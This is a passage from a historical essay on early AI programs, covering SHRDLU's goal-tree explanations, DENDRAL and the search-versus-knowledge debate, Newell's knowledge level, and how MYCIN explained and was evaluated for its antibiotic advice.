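The frame helps with the sentence "John tickled the girl with the feather". The grammar allows either that John used the feather or that the girl had it. A feather fits the frame's instrument slot, so the program selects the first reading. In "John tickled the girl with the funny nose", the nose doesn't fit the instrument slot, but it does fit a frame for "girl" as part of a description. If an earlier sentence mentions that one of the girls has a feather in her hat, the program should be ready to revise its reading of the first example.

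Defaults let a program withdraw a conclusion, which the Advice Taker's logic did not allow. If "the car works" is a default, the program replaces it on learning that the battery is flat, and can also drop any plan that depends on the car.

Someone inspecting the system can easily read a default, but can also easily mistake it for something the input stated. Suppose the program reads only that John tickled the girl, and later answers that he used a feather. The answer is plausible, but it came from the frame. A user can find this out only if the program records which values it read and which it assumed. The frame also contains only the fact that people usually tickle with feathers, not the reason they do.

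### Why SHRDLU moved the pyramid

In the abstract of his 1971 report, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding Natural Language*, Winograd wrote that SHRDLU had "a simple model of its own mentality". This model allowed it to answer questions about its own actions.

In the published conversation, the user asks for a stack made of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. One of the red blocks is a cube with a small green pyramid on top, so the program has to move the pyramid first. Its goals, slightly simplified, form a tree:

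```
Stack up the large red block, a green cube and the red cube
  Put the large red block on the table
  Put the green cube on the large red block
  Put the red cube on the green cube
    Clean off the red cube
      Get rid of the green pyramid
        Pick up the green pyramid
```

To answer a "why" question, SHRDLU finds the action in this tree and reports the goal one level up. When the user asks why it picked up the pyramid, it replies "to get rid of it". If the user keeps asking why, the answers are "to clean off the red cube", "to put it on a large green cube", then the goal of building the whole stack, and finally "because you asked me to". To answer a "how" question, SHRDLU lists the goals directly below the one in question.

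These answers are faithful because the tree of goals was part of the process that moved the arm. Each goal is in the tree because the procedure for the goal above it called for it. Unlike "I blocked your row" in the noughts-and-crosses program, SHRDLU's reasons weren't written separately to be printed afterwards. SHRDLU also checks that an event happened before explaining it. When asked why it dropped a block it had never dropped, it replies that it can't explain "a non-existent event".

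Even so, "because you asked me to" is slightly misleading. The user had asked for a green cube or a pyramid, and the program chose a green cube with nothing on top of it. Winograd mentions this in his commentary on the conversation, but it appears in none of SHRDLU's answers. Climbing the tree shows what each action was for but not what else would have served the same purpose, so it gives only part of a strategic explanation. The climb is also short because the world is so small. Five questions lead from one movement of the arm back to the user's request. For a task with thousands of steps, the program would need some way to decide which goals were worth reporting.

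When the user asks whether a pyramid can support another pyramid, SHRDLU answers "I don't know". There is no example on the table, and Winograd notes that the program cannot examine its own procedures, even though they determine what it can do. When the user then tells it to stack two pyramids, it tries, fails and replies "I can't". It gives no justification for either answer. A stored sentence saying that nothing can rest on a pyramid would have let SHRDLU answer the question and explain the failure. That fact was only implicit in SHRDLU's procedures, so a user who wanted the reason had to read the code.

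## The declared shift from search to knowledge, 1965–1983

Winograd invented SHRDLU's world of toy blocks, but in the same years a group at Stanford, led by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, was writing a program called DENDRAL for a real problem in chemistry: working out how the atoms of an unknown compound fit together. DENDRAL had an exhaustive search at its centre and a growing body of chemical rules around it. Feigenbaum came to regard the rules as the main reason it worked. By 1977 two researchers at MIT were announcing that the whole field had moved from search to knowledge, but Allen Newell, who had built his career on search, doubted it.

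### How DENDRAL identified a molecule

A chemical formula gives the number of atoms of each element but not their arrangement. DENDRAL's main evidence about the arrangement came from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks up molecules with a beam of electrons and records the masses and relative amounts of the fragments. The program worked in three stages:

1. It planned, using chemists' rules to find patterns in the spectrum. From these it drew up one list of groups of atoms that the molecule had to contain and another of groups that it could not contain.
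2. It generated every arrangement of the atoms that obeyed both lists, using an algorithm of Lederberg's that never produced the same arrangement twice.
3. It tested the candidates with a rough model of the instrument, which predicted a spectrum for each one. It then ranked them by how well the predictions matched the real spectrum.

In *Heuristic DENDRAL* (1969), Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum give the example of 3-octanone, a chain of eight carbon atoms with an oxygen atom on the third. Its formula allows 790 arrangements without rings if the only constraint is how many bonds each atom can form. Of these, 698 are chemically stable. The planning rules cut the 698 to three, including the correct structure.

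The rule that contributed most identifies an ethyl ketone, in which a two-carbon "ethyl" group is attached to the carbon that holds the oxygen. The spectrum must first pass a general test for ketones, then have four high peaks, each at least 11% of the height of the tallest. The whole molecule has a mass of 128.

| Mass at which the rule requires a high peak | Height in the spectrum |
|---|---|
| 57 | 80% |
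| 72 | 44% |
| 99 (the whole molecule less 29) | 31% |
| 71 (the whole molecule less 57) | 36% |

A similar rule for propyl ketones requires a high peak at 86. The spectrum has only 2% there, so the propyl group went on the forbidden list.

The rule does not include the reason for these numbers. Ketones tend to break beside the carbon that holds the oxygen. Losing an ethyl group, which has a mass of 29, leaves 99. A break on the other side of that carbon gives pieces of 57 and 71. The peak at 72 comes from a fragment whose atoms have rearranged. The model DENDRAL used for testing contained some of this chemistry, but the planning rule did not refer to it.

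Anyone who inspected the run could see that the program had passed over nearly all the stable arrangements because they did not fit the pattern the rule had found. This explains the program's strategy better than a list of 698 rejected structures would. It is also less secure, because a planning rule may exclude the right structure. Lederberg's algorithm alone is certain to include it if the formula is correct and the molecule has no rings. Buchanan and his co-authors acknowledged this, and when a run failed they went back to the chemists and changed the program.

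### From eleven million candidates to one

Larger molecules made the planning rules indispensable. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, in *On Generality and Problem Solving*, published in 1971, counted the candidates that remained as the program received more information:

| Compound | Possible structures | Left by rules for the mass spectrum | Left when the number of methyl groups is also known |
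|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Di-n-decyl ether | 11,428,365 | 22,366 | 1 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecyl amine | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |
| Bis-2-ethylhexyl ether | 151,375 | 780 | 21 |
| 3,7-dimethyl-1-octyl alcohol | 989 | 211 | 41 |

The figures in the first row fit a plan that puts an oxygen atom in the middle with a carbon on each side, and leaves nine more carbons to arrange at each end. Each group of nine carbons can be arranged in 211 ways. Since the order of the ends doesn't matter, this gives 211 × 212 ÷ 2 = 22,366 structures.

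Narrowing the 22,366 structures to one required a second instrument, a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, which can show how many methyl groups (a carbon with three hydrogens) a molecule contains. In an ether of this kind, the free end of every chain or branch is a methyl group. This ether has two methyl groups, so neither chain can branch, and only one of the candidates has no branches. A person can follow that argument in a few seconds, and given the data it is conclusive.

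Rules for interpreting the mass spectrum shortened the list by a factor of about 500, and additional data, with rules for interpreting it, accounted for the rest of the reduction. For the amine, the mass spectrum rules shortened the list by a factor of only about 11. Feigenbaum and his co-authors pointed out that human experts could do no better from the mass spectrum alone. The table is good evidence that knowledge can replace search, but some of the reduction came from the additional data.

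The group also learned that having the right knowledge was not enough. In one experiment they applied their full theory of mass spectrometry to every partial structure while the generator was building it. The theory took too long to apply. It was also most informative about the ends of a molecule, but the generator started from the middle, so the checks ruled out few structures early on, when doing so would have saved the most work.

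### The knowledge principle

In 1968 Feigenbaum proposed, as "a kind of 'law of nature'", that the more kinds of problem a program can handle, the less powerful it is on each, and that power comes from information about the specific task. DENDRAL seemed to support this. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that its specialised methods solved some amine problems up to thirty thousand times faster than its most general ones. An average amine problem took about half a second, and the plan often left only one candidate, so there was nothing to search.

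The law became a slogan. Stefik, in *From Early Knowledge Systems to Distributed Intelligence*, recalls that Feigenbaum and others declared that "knowledge is power", in opposition to earlier researchers who had favored search and clever inference. On this view, a program's performance depends mainly on its knowledge of the subject and much less on its method of inference. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described a new occupation, the knowledge engineer, who acquires experts' knowledge and uses it in programs. He listed explaining a program's line of reasoning among the technical problems of the job.

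The 1971 paper was more moderate than the slogan. It proposed combining specialists and generalists in one program, with a switch at the front to select the rules for the relevant chemical family. If no such rules existed, the program would fall back on its general search. Specialised rules can give a chemist the idea behind an identification and still be wrong about the molecule. The paper reports that an earlier version of DENDRAL had excluded the correct structure for two nine-carbon ketones, and the group had to change its rules.

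### A change of paradigm, announced from MIT

In 1977, Goldstein and Papert wrote, "Today there has been a shift in paradigm." They explained that early researchers had hoped to find a few simple and powerful techniques, and that many people came to identify AI with heuristic search. They wrote that the fundamental problem was now how to represent large amounts of knowledge so that a program could use it effectively.

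They quoted a passage in which Minsky and Papert described the two strategies. The "power" strategy is to increase computing power generally, through new kinds of computer, more general deduction or better search algorithms. Each improvement is meant to be uniform, helping a program regardless of what it knows. The "knowledge" strategy is to find better ways to express, recognise and use many particular kinds of knowledge. On this view, a scientist who solves a new problem uses facts, models, analogies and habits of self-discipline that suit the problem, as well as general methods. Minsky and Papert suggested that very intelligent people may owe their ability to knowledge about organising knowledge, and that without the effects of that knowledge their thinking might differ little from a child's.

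Goldstein and Papert linked this to the psychologist Jean Piaget. On their reading of him, a young child already has the necessary biological equipment, and later gains in intelligence come from acquiring knowledge. They similarly concluded that the fundamental difficulties for computers lay in representation, not hardware. This conclusion went further than their evidence. The failures of uniform search showed that it was too weak on the machines of the time, but did not show how much faster machines or better search would help.

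### Newell's reply

Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, listed some thirty disputes that had occupied researchers, most of them choices between two things. He dated "search versus knowledge" to 1965–1980 and described its consequence as an "apparent paradigm shift within AI".

In his account, the dispute began after early researchers succeeded in identifying what their programs had in common. They had thought of the programs only as very complex, but by 1965 they could see that the main ones all used heuristic search. This made the field look narrower, and some researchers reacted by arguing that the essence of intelligence lay in large amounts of specific knowledge.

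Newell doubted that a paradigm had changed. He agreed that research had expanded greatly to include programs with a lot of knowledge about one subject, but heuristic search kept appearing in those programs. Where it did not, he wrote, the problems were "extremely easy relative to the knowledge put into the system". Work on search also continued, and by 1975 highly successful chess programs examined a million positions per move. He thought the field had broadened and that the dispute was moot by 1980.

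His remark about easy problems is hard to test. DENDRAL solved some amine problems without searching through candidates, including one with over 14 million possible structures. Newell could answer that the problem was easy for a program with those rules, and Feigenbaum could reply that this was his point. They agreed about what the program did but disagreed about whether solving a problem that knowledge has made easy still demonstrates intelligence.

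The more useful part of the reply is a distinction between two kinds of search. The first is a search through possible steps or answers to a problem, where the possibilities multiply. The second is a search of the system's own memory for knowledge to guide the first. The designer builds this memory in advance so that it can be searched quickly, and the possibilities in it need not multiply. According to Newell, an intelligent system requires both.

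DENDRAL's handling of amines illustrates the difference. The number of possible structures rises from 4 for amines with three carbon atoms to more than 14 million for those with twenty. The planner, however, checks only 31 central groups of atoms against the spectrum and discards those that fail.

The two searches also leave different evidence. A record of the first lists the candidates the program tried, but a reader often can't tell why those candidates came up without a record of the second, which lists the knowledge the program looked up. Even a full record of both doesn't show relevant knowledge that the program had in memory but failed to find. Bar-Hillel had raised this problem against the Advice Taker.

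### What each laboratory had to gain

Newell warned his readers that he was "not just a participant but a partisan". He and Simon, at Carnegie Mellon University, had based their theory of intelligence on heuristic search. Their work was still part of the field's foundation if the field had only broadened, but it belonged to the old paradigm if the paradigm had shifted.

Researchers at MIT, where Minsky had proposed frames, announced the shift. Newell credited one group there with raising the issue of frames and most of the dispute over procedures. Goldstein and Papert wrote their paper under a contract from the US National Institute of Education, and predicted that theories like theirs would transform teaching. That prediction is much more attractive if intelligence consists largely of knowledge, since schools can teach knowledge.

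Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had programs that did useful work. This mattered because, as Newell recalled, the US defence research agency DARPA spent the 1970s pressing AI researchers for practical results. There was also money to be made from selling expert-system technology. *Edward Feigenbaum's CV* lists him as chairman of the board of Teknowledge in 1981–1982 and a member of the board of IntelliCorp from 1984 to 1992, and both companies sold it. But he had stated his law in 1968, so these interests can't have been the source of the idea, though they may have helped promote it.

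The laboratories that favoured knowledge wanted different kinds of it. MIT researchers mostly wanted common sense, which a program needs to understand a simple story, and they were content to study it with toy blocks. At Stanford, Feigenbaum wanted expertise in one subject at a time and treated generality as a drawback. McCarthy, also there, wanted knowledge in the form of logic. When Newell publicly suggested to him that logic was a tool for analysing knowledge, not for intelligent agents to reason with, McCarthy flatly disagreed.

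Many of the new programs still searched, as anyone could check. Whether search and knowledge were one paradigm or two depends partly on how "paradigm" is defined, and everyone involved had a stake in the answer.

### The knowledge level

Newell had already tried to work out what it means to say that a program knows something. Engineers describe one computer at several levels, for instance as circuits, as bits or as a program, and *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) proposed a further level above the program. This level contains only an agent, with a body of knowledge, some goals and a set of possible actions. One law, the principle of rationality, connects them: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

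Knowledge is then whatever an observer can attribute to the agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from this law. This defines knowledge only by what it does. The data structures that make the behaviour possible belong to the level below, which Newell called the symbol level.

People make predictions of this kind all the time. If a friend has promised to come to a restaurant and knows where it is, we expect the friend to turn up, and we need no theory of how the friend's brain plans a journey. We work out what we would do with the same goal in the same surroundings. This also works for programs, including ones that nobody has written yet, so a designer can specify what a component should know before deciding how it will work.

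A knowledge-level explanation gives reasons for an action but leaves out the process that produced it. It is closest to a justification, because it shows how the action serves a goal. It contains no trace, so it doesn't show which options the program considered first. The noughts-and-crosses program's sentence "I blocked your row" can therefore be fair at the knowledge level even if it misdescribes the mechanism.

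Knowledge-level explanations are often most useful when a program fails. Newell's example is a chess program that can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions. The program as it stands would not find the right move with any amount of further processing. Other failures happen because a program has the knowledge but can't access it in time, and these need a different repair. Newell's slogan was that representation equals knowledge plus access.

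Feigenbaum and colleagues wrote that DENDRAL's planning rules for amines took theory the program already used to test candidates and turned it from "first principles" into "cookbook recipes". They also wrote another program to derive such recipes automatically. In Newell's terms, much of the thirty-thousandfold gain in speed therefore came from better access to chemistry that DENDRAL already had. The slogan that knowledge is power leaves out that a program must also hold the knowledge in a form it can find and apply quickly.

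Newell admitted that his new knowledge level was a poor approximation in many cases. It implies that anyone who learns a set of mathematical axioms immediately knows every theorem that follows from them. It also often fails to determine what an agent will do. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a princess must direct her lover to one of two doors. One hides a tiger and the other a rival whom he will have to marry. A complete list of what the princess knows and wants would not reveal her choice. Newell called this "radical incompleteness" and thought that whole ranges of behaviour could be explained only at the level below.

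If two actions both lead to the goal, Newell's rules permit either, so the knowledge level also can't explain ordinary choices, such as why SHRDLU stacked a green cube when a pyramid would have worked too.

### Trading search for knowledge

If memory can guide a search, a designer can trade stored knowledge for search, or the reverse. In 1990 Newell presented this trade-off as a graph. One axis is preparation, the knowledge a system stores in advance, and the other is deliberation, the searching it does once it has a problem. Each curve on the graph joins combinations that perform equally well. A designer can keep performance the same by adding to one and cutting the other, or improve it by adding to either without cutting the other.

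Chess provides the extreme cases of reliance on search and on knowledge. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, compares the computer Deep Blue with the world champion Garry Kasparov in their 1997 match. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about two. Kasparov lost only narrowly because his knowledge of chess made up for most of the hundred-millionfold difference in speed.

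Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, set out to study the trade-off between search and knowledge experimentally. A program with perfect knowledge of a game would not need to search, and one that could search a game exhaustively would not need heuristic knowledge. Interesting games fall between these extremes, and for two decades most of the improvement in programs had come from search, through faster machines and better algorithms.

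The published results for chess seemed to contradict the idea that search and knowledge trade off in a curve. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) summarises experiments in which a program played a copy of itself that searched one ply (one move by one player) less. The deeper program scored about 80% of the points, and earlier researchers had found roughly the same advantage at each depth they tried. In the usual chess rating system, a score of 80% corresponds to a gap of about 240 rating points. If every extra ply were worth 240 rating points, strength would rise in a straight line with depth, and a designer would have little reason to work on knowledge as long as computers kept getting faster.

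In Othello and checkers, by contrast, each additional ply brought a smaller benefit than the one before. By 1996 the developers of the checkers program Chinook thought that deeper search would gain the program very little, and that further progress would have to come from better knowledge.

Junghanns and Schaeffer tested all three games with a new measure called a "noisy oracle". (In computer science, an oracle is a source of correct answers, and a noisy oracle is sometimes wrong.) The results supported a revised trade-off curve for all three. They concluded that the earlier chess results were misleading, and that the apparent straight line came from properties of chess and of chess programs. This could happen if programs searching to modest depths still make so many mistakes that a slightly deeper opponent always finds plenty to exploit. The benefit of searching deeper would then start to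 shrink only at depths the earlier experiments had not reached.

These curves measure only how well a program plays, and a program that relies more on knowledge and less on search isn't necessarily easier to explain. In these experiments, knowledge is whatever makes a program's judgement of a position more accurate. It may be a rule that a person can read, but in a fast game program it is usually a formula that adds up features of the position into a single number.

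## How MYCIN explained its advice, 1972–1984

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford began writing in 1972, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection. Doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism. The program therefore had to decide which organisms were probably causing disease, what they were, which drugs might work and which to recommend.

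The doctor remained responsible for the treatment, so MYCIN's designers wanted the program to defend its advice. Explanation was one of three goals in their October 1973 grant application. They also wanted their medical experts, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, to be able to criticise the program's reasoning. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* recounts that the group first considered a network of linked facts but switched to if-then rules, which Cohen and Axline found easier to understand. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

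### A rule in LISP and in English

The group wrote the rules in the programming language LISP, and the program could translate them. Rule 009 has two conditions and a conclusion:

| Part of the rule | LISP | MYCIN's English |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` | The gram stain of the organism is gramneg |
| Second condition | `(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)` | The morphology of the organism is coccus |
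| Conclusion | `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)` | There is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the identity of the organism is Neisseria |

The Gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into positive and negative groups, and a coccus is a round bacterium. CNTXT stands for whichever organism the program is considering. The 800 means 0.8, the strength of the conclusion if both conditions are certain.

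Scott, Clancey and colleagues report in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that the MYCIN group built every rule from a library of 60 functions. Each function had a template, a piece of English with blanks for the details. The program could therefore translate a new rule into English without anyone writing a description of it, as long as the rule used existing functions.

### From the goal to a question

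MYCIN worked by backward chaining, which means starting from a goal and looking for rules that could establish it. Its top rule was to choose drugs if the patient had an organism that needed treatment. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, follows the program from there to a question:

1. To find out whether an organism needs treatment, the program looks up Rule 090, which applies to organisms associated with significant disease.
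2. To find out whether the organism is significant, it looks up five more rules. One of them, Rule 038, counts an organism as probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
3. Rule 038 requires the site of the sample. No rule can infer the site, so the program asks the doctor.

MYCIN asked the doctor for laboratory results and used its rules to infer them only if the doctor did not know them. For matters of judgement, such as whether an organism had merely contaminated the sample, it tried the rules first. It tried every rule that might help with a goal, rather than stopping at the first success, because most rules provided only partial evidence.

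### Adding up uncertain evidence

DENDRAL's rules for chemistry were definite, but Cohen and Axline used words such as "suggests" to describe what a finding meant. The group represented this uncertainty with certainty factors, numbers from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths X and Y, their combined strength is X + Y(1 − X). The second rule removes a fraction Y of the doubt that the first one left. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.4 combine to 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.88, and the result is the same in either order.

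A rule contributes less if its conditions are uncertain. Suppose a rule of strength 0.8 has three conditions, with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. MYCIN multiplies the lowest certainty by the rule's strength, so the rule contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less counts as failed.

These numbers do not behave like probabilities, although they look like them. In one consultation, MYCIN listed eight possible identities for a single organism, beginning with *E. coli* at 0.74 and bacteroides at 0.7. They add up to about 2.5, although Shortliffe had written that the total for competing identities could not exceed 1. The formula also approaches certainty quickly. Ten rules with a strength of only 0.2 each combine to give 0.89.

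A more serious difficulty for a doctor reading a rule is that the number may include how harmful a mistake would be. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the example of the bacterium *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns. The group raised its weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The printed rule contains only the resulting number, so a reader cannot separate how likely the organism is from how dangerous it would be to miss.

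The same chapter describes an error that no printed rule would have revealed. Under the original formula for conflicting evidence, eight or nine supporting rules could raise the certainty of a conclusion to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199, just below the threshold. Each rule might be medically sensible, but the inference engine combined them badly. From about 1977, a new formula gave more than 0.99 in this case. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended a representation grounded in probability theory that avoids many of the limitations of certainty factors.

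### WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recalls that Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that printed in LISP the rule behind the current question. At a weekly meeting the group realised that an English version would be useful to doctors. In 1973 Anthony Gorry of MIT, who had worked on a program for diagnosing kidney failure, argued that experts need to see the steps and facts in a deduction so they can correct them. Randall Davis then replaced RULE with two commands, WHY and HOW, and had MYCIN keep a history tree of its goals and the rules it tried for each.

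Here is part of one tree, in simplified form:

```
Goal: identity of the organism
  Asked the doctor (question 7)
  Rule 009 failed
  Rule 003 succeeded
    Goal: category of the organism
      Rule 037 succeeded
        Goal: did the patient catch the infection in hospital?
          Asked the doctor (question 15)
```

(Scott and colleagues' diagram gives Rule 009's first condition as the one that failed. In the consultation they print with it, however, the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, so the second condition should have failed.)

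At question 15, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN treated this as "which goal needs this?" and went one level up the goal tree, where Rule 037 linked the question to the organism's category. It first listed the conditions already established, that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). It then gave the remaining condition, that the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. If that was also true, there would be evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

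When the doctor asked WHY a second time, MYCIN explained the next level up in its reasoning. It needed the category to find the organism's identity using Rule 003, which compares the organism with known members of its category. The printed version of the rule is hard to follow because it gives the properties to compare as "air conformation", which runs together the program's labels for oxygen requirement and growth pattern.

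HOW worked in the other direction, showing which rules had established a conclusion. Each line of an answer had a number, so the doctor could ask how MYCIN had concluded that the organism was facultative. The reply cited Rule 027, which had given evidence of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing without oxygen). When the doctor asked where the gram stain result came from, MYCIN displayed "You said so" and cited question 11.

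SHRDLU had answered questions about its toy blocks by moving up and down a tree of goals similar to MYCIN's. MYCIN's answers also included the rule connecting each goal to the next, so a doctor could follow the steps and also disagree with the medical knowledge behind them.

### Faithful by construction

MYCIN's inference engine ran the same stored rules that its explanation program translated. LISP makes this easy because a program can examine code as data. When the group changed a rule, the advice and the explanation changed together. An earlier version of Rule 037, for instance, required the organism to be aerobic and did not mention hospitals. After the revision, MYCIN asked about hospitals and could explain why without anyone having to write a new explanation.

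This guarantee applied only to the rules. The explanation program did not examine the inference engine's code. Scott and colleagues wrote a separate routine for each type of question, which incorporated their own knowledge of how the engine worked. If a programmer had changed the engine without updating these routines, some answers could have become false.

Some of MYCIN's behaviour also came from outside the rules. The group first wrote the procedure for choosing among drugs directly in LISP, where the explanation routines could not access it, and Clancey worked on moving it into rules. MYCIN also asked for an organism's stain and shape as soon as the organism came up, before any rule needed them, because doctors were annoyed when a consultation didn't begin with the basic questions. Shortliffe defended this by arguing that the rules would have needed the answers anyway. But a rule that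 uses the stain shows only why the information is useful, not why the program asked for it at that moment.

The English wording could also mislead. One question was whether the dose of an earlier drug had been "adequate", and the rules depended on the doctor who answered and the expert who wrote the rules meaning the same thing by that word.

### The questions the designers wanted answered

Scott and colleagues listed nine things that a user should be able to find out:

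- how the program made a decision
- how it used a piece of information
- what it decided about part of the problem
- why it did not use a piece of information
- why it failed to reach a decision
- why it needed a piece of information
- why it did not need a piece of information
- how it will find something out
- what it is doing now

The WHY and HOW commands were enough during a consultation. For other questions, MYCIN accepted typed English, which it matched against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of about 1,400 words.

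Negative questions were the most ambitious to support because MYCIN had to explain something it had not done. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN found the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, Rule 033, and reported that the rule requires a round organism. When asked why the organism wasn't round, MYCIN replied that the organism was definitely rod-shaped, which excluded every other shape. MYCIN could also report that it had skipped a rule to avoid circular reasoning.

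SHRDLU could not explain why it had passed over an equally good alternative, but MYCIN often could, because its tree recorded which rules had failed and why. *Explanation*, a university lecture page on EMYCIN (a tool for building similar systems), describes a simpler method, which evaluates the relevant rules again and reports the first condition that fails. This works as long as none of the facts have changed since the original run.

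MYCIN could also summarise how it approached a type of problem. When asked how it recognised *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, it replied that the relevant rules generally used the site of the sample, the stain and the shape, and that the stain and shape tended to appear together. This gives a doctor some idea of the program's strategy, but it describes patterns in the rules rather than an instruction the program followed.

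None of the nine questions let a doctor ask why a rule was medically correct. A doctor who typed WHY at question 15 might have wanted to know what being in hospital has to do with the type of bacterium, but MYCIN could only print Rule 037. Clancey later made this gap the centre of his criticism. When the designers examined poor answers in 1979 and 1980, they also found that MYCIN did not take earlier questions into account and that some simple questions could mean four or five different things.

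### How good was the advice?

The group evaluated MYCIN's recommendations three times. In the first two studies, experts who knew they were judging a computer program approved of about 75% of its advice. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains that this number was hard to interpret, because nobody knew how often the experts would have approved of a human specialist's advice, and some may have applied stricter standards to a computer.

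*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes the third study, in which a doctor unfamiliar with the program's methods selected ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient actually received and put all the prescriptions into the same format. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one source was a computer. They gave 800 ratings in total.

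| Source of the prescriptions | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty members | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

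The result is good evidence that MYCIN could choose drugs for meningitis about as well as Stanford's specialists, but much weaker evidence that it was better. MYCIN led the highest-rated faculty member by two ratings out of 80, and the significant difference Yu and colleagues report is among the ten sources as a whole. Ten cases is also a small sample, as they acknowledged.

The specialists disagreed considerably with one another. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, and the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The doctors who treated the patients also never missed a treatable organism, but they did this partly by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

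The evaluators saw only the prescriptions, so the study tested neither MYCIN's explanations nor the reasoning behind its choices. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists the quality of advice, the correctness of reasoning and the ability to explain as separate things to assess, and notes that the designers of some expert systems care only about the quality of advice.

### What physicians said they wanted

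The main evidence on explanation is Teach and Shortliffe's 1980 survey of 146 physicians, reported in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing, and 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors who had not. The second group made up 41% of those who received the questionnaire. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

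| Requirement | Average rating |
|---|---:|
| Explain its decisions about diagnosis and treatment | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

Explanation ranked first among the 15 statements. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, even if it was impressively accurate. The survey doesn't establish this, because it asked what physicians wanted from such systems, not whether they would use one that lacked explanations. The comparison with accuracy is also uneven, because both statements about accuracy required perfection. A physician could reject both and still insist that a program be right as often as a specialist,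 but no statement covered that view.

The sample also limits the result, because nearly all the tutorial participants were academics or had academic affiliations, and the comparison group came from a similar population. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect markedly different answers from a national survey, but warned in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty.

### Why doctors did not use it on the wards

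Stanford never used MYCIN routinely to treat patients. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* says that the program was ready for clinical testing but that its designers knew doctors were unlikely to accept it. Most doctors seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the shared research computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

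Backward chaining contributed to the problem because it left MYCIN in control of the conversation. A doctor who had noticed something crucial had to wait until the program asked about it. But backward chaining also gave each question a place in the tree, which made WHY easy to answer, and it let MYCIN ask for short replies, so the group did not need to write a program that could understand a free description of a patient.

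The designers applied these lessons to ONCOCIN, a program that helped manage chemotherapy and went into limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. Doctors could enter information in any order, on a screen that resembled their usual paper form. Entering the information took five to seven minutes and replaced filling in the form by hand.

Since nobody had used MYCIN on the wards, the designers could not prove that its explanations affected whether doctors accepted its advice. They stopped active work on the program in late 1978, keeping it for demonstrations and student projects. Over the next five years, new antibiotics changed the treatment of several common infections. MYCIN's explanations still matched the rules it used, but some of those rules had become out of date.

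## What rule-based explanations left out, 1976–1995

MYCIN's designers expected that rules good enough for treating patients would also be good enough for teaching. William Clancey, who joined the project in January 1975, tested this expectation with GUIDON, a tutoring program that was running by early 1979. GUIDON gave medical students a case that MYCIN could solve and compared their answers with MYCIN's rules.

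GUIDON kept its 200 or so teaching rules separate from the medical ones, so Clancey could swap in the rules of SACON, a program for structural engineers, and have a working tutor in about an hour. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey (1986) describes the exchange that made him doubt the medical rules. A student working on a 34-year-old patient suggested the bacterium *Neisseria* and gave the patient's age as a reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*. MYCIN did have a rule that linked *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55, but it had not yet established the rule's other conditions and so had not applied it. GUIDON checked the student's answer against what MYCIN had concluded so far.

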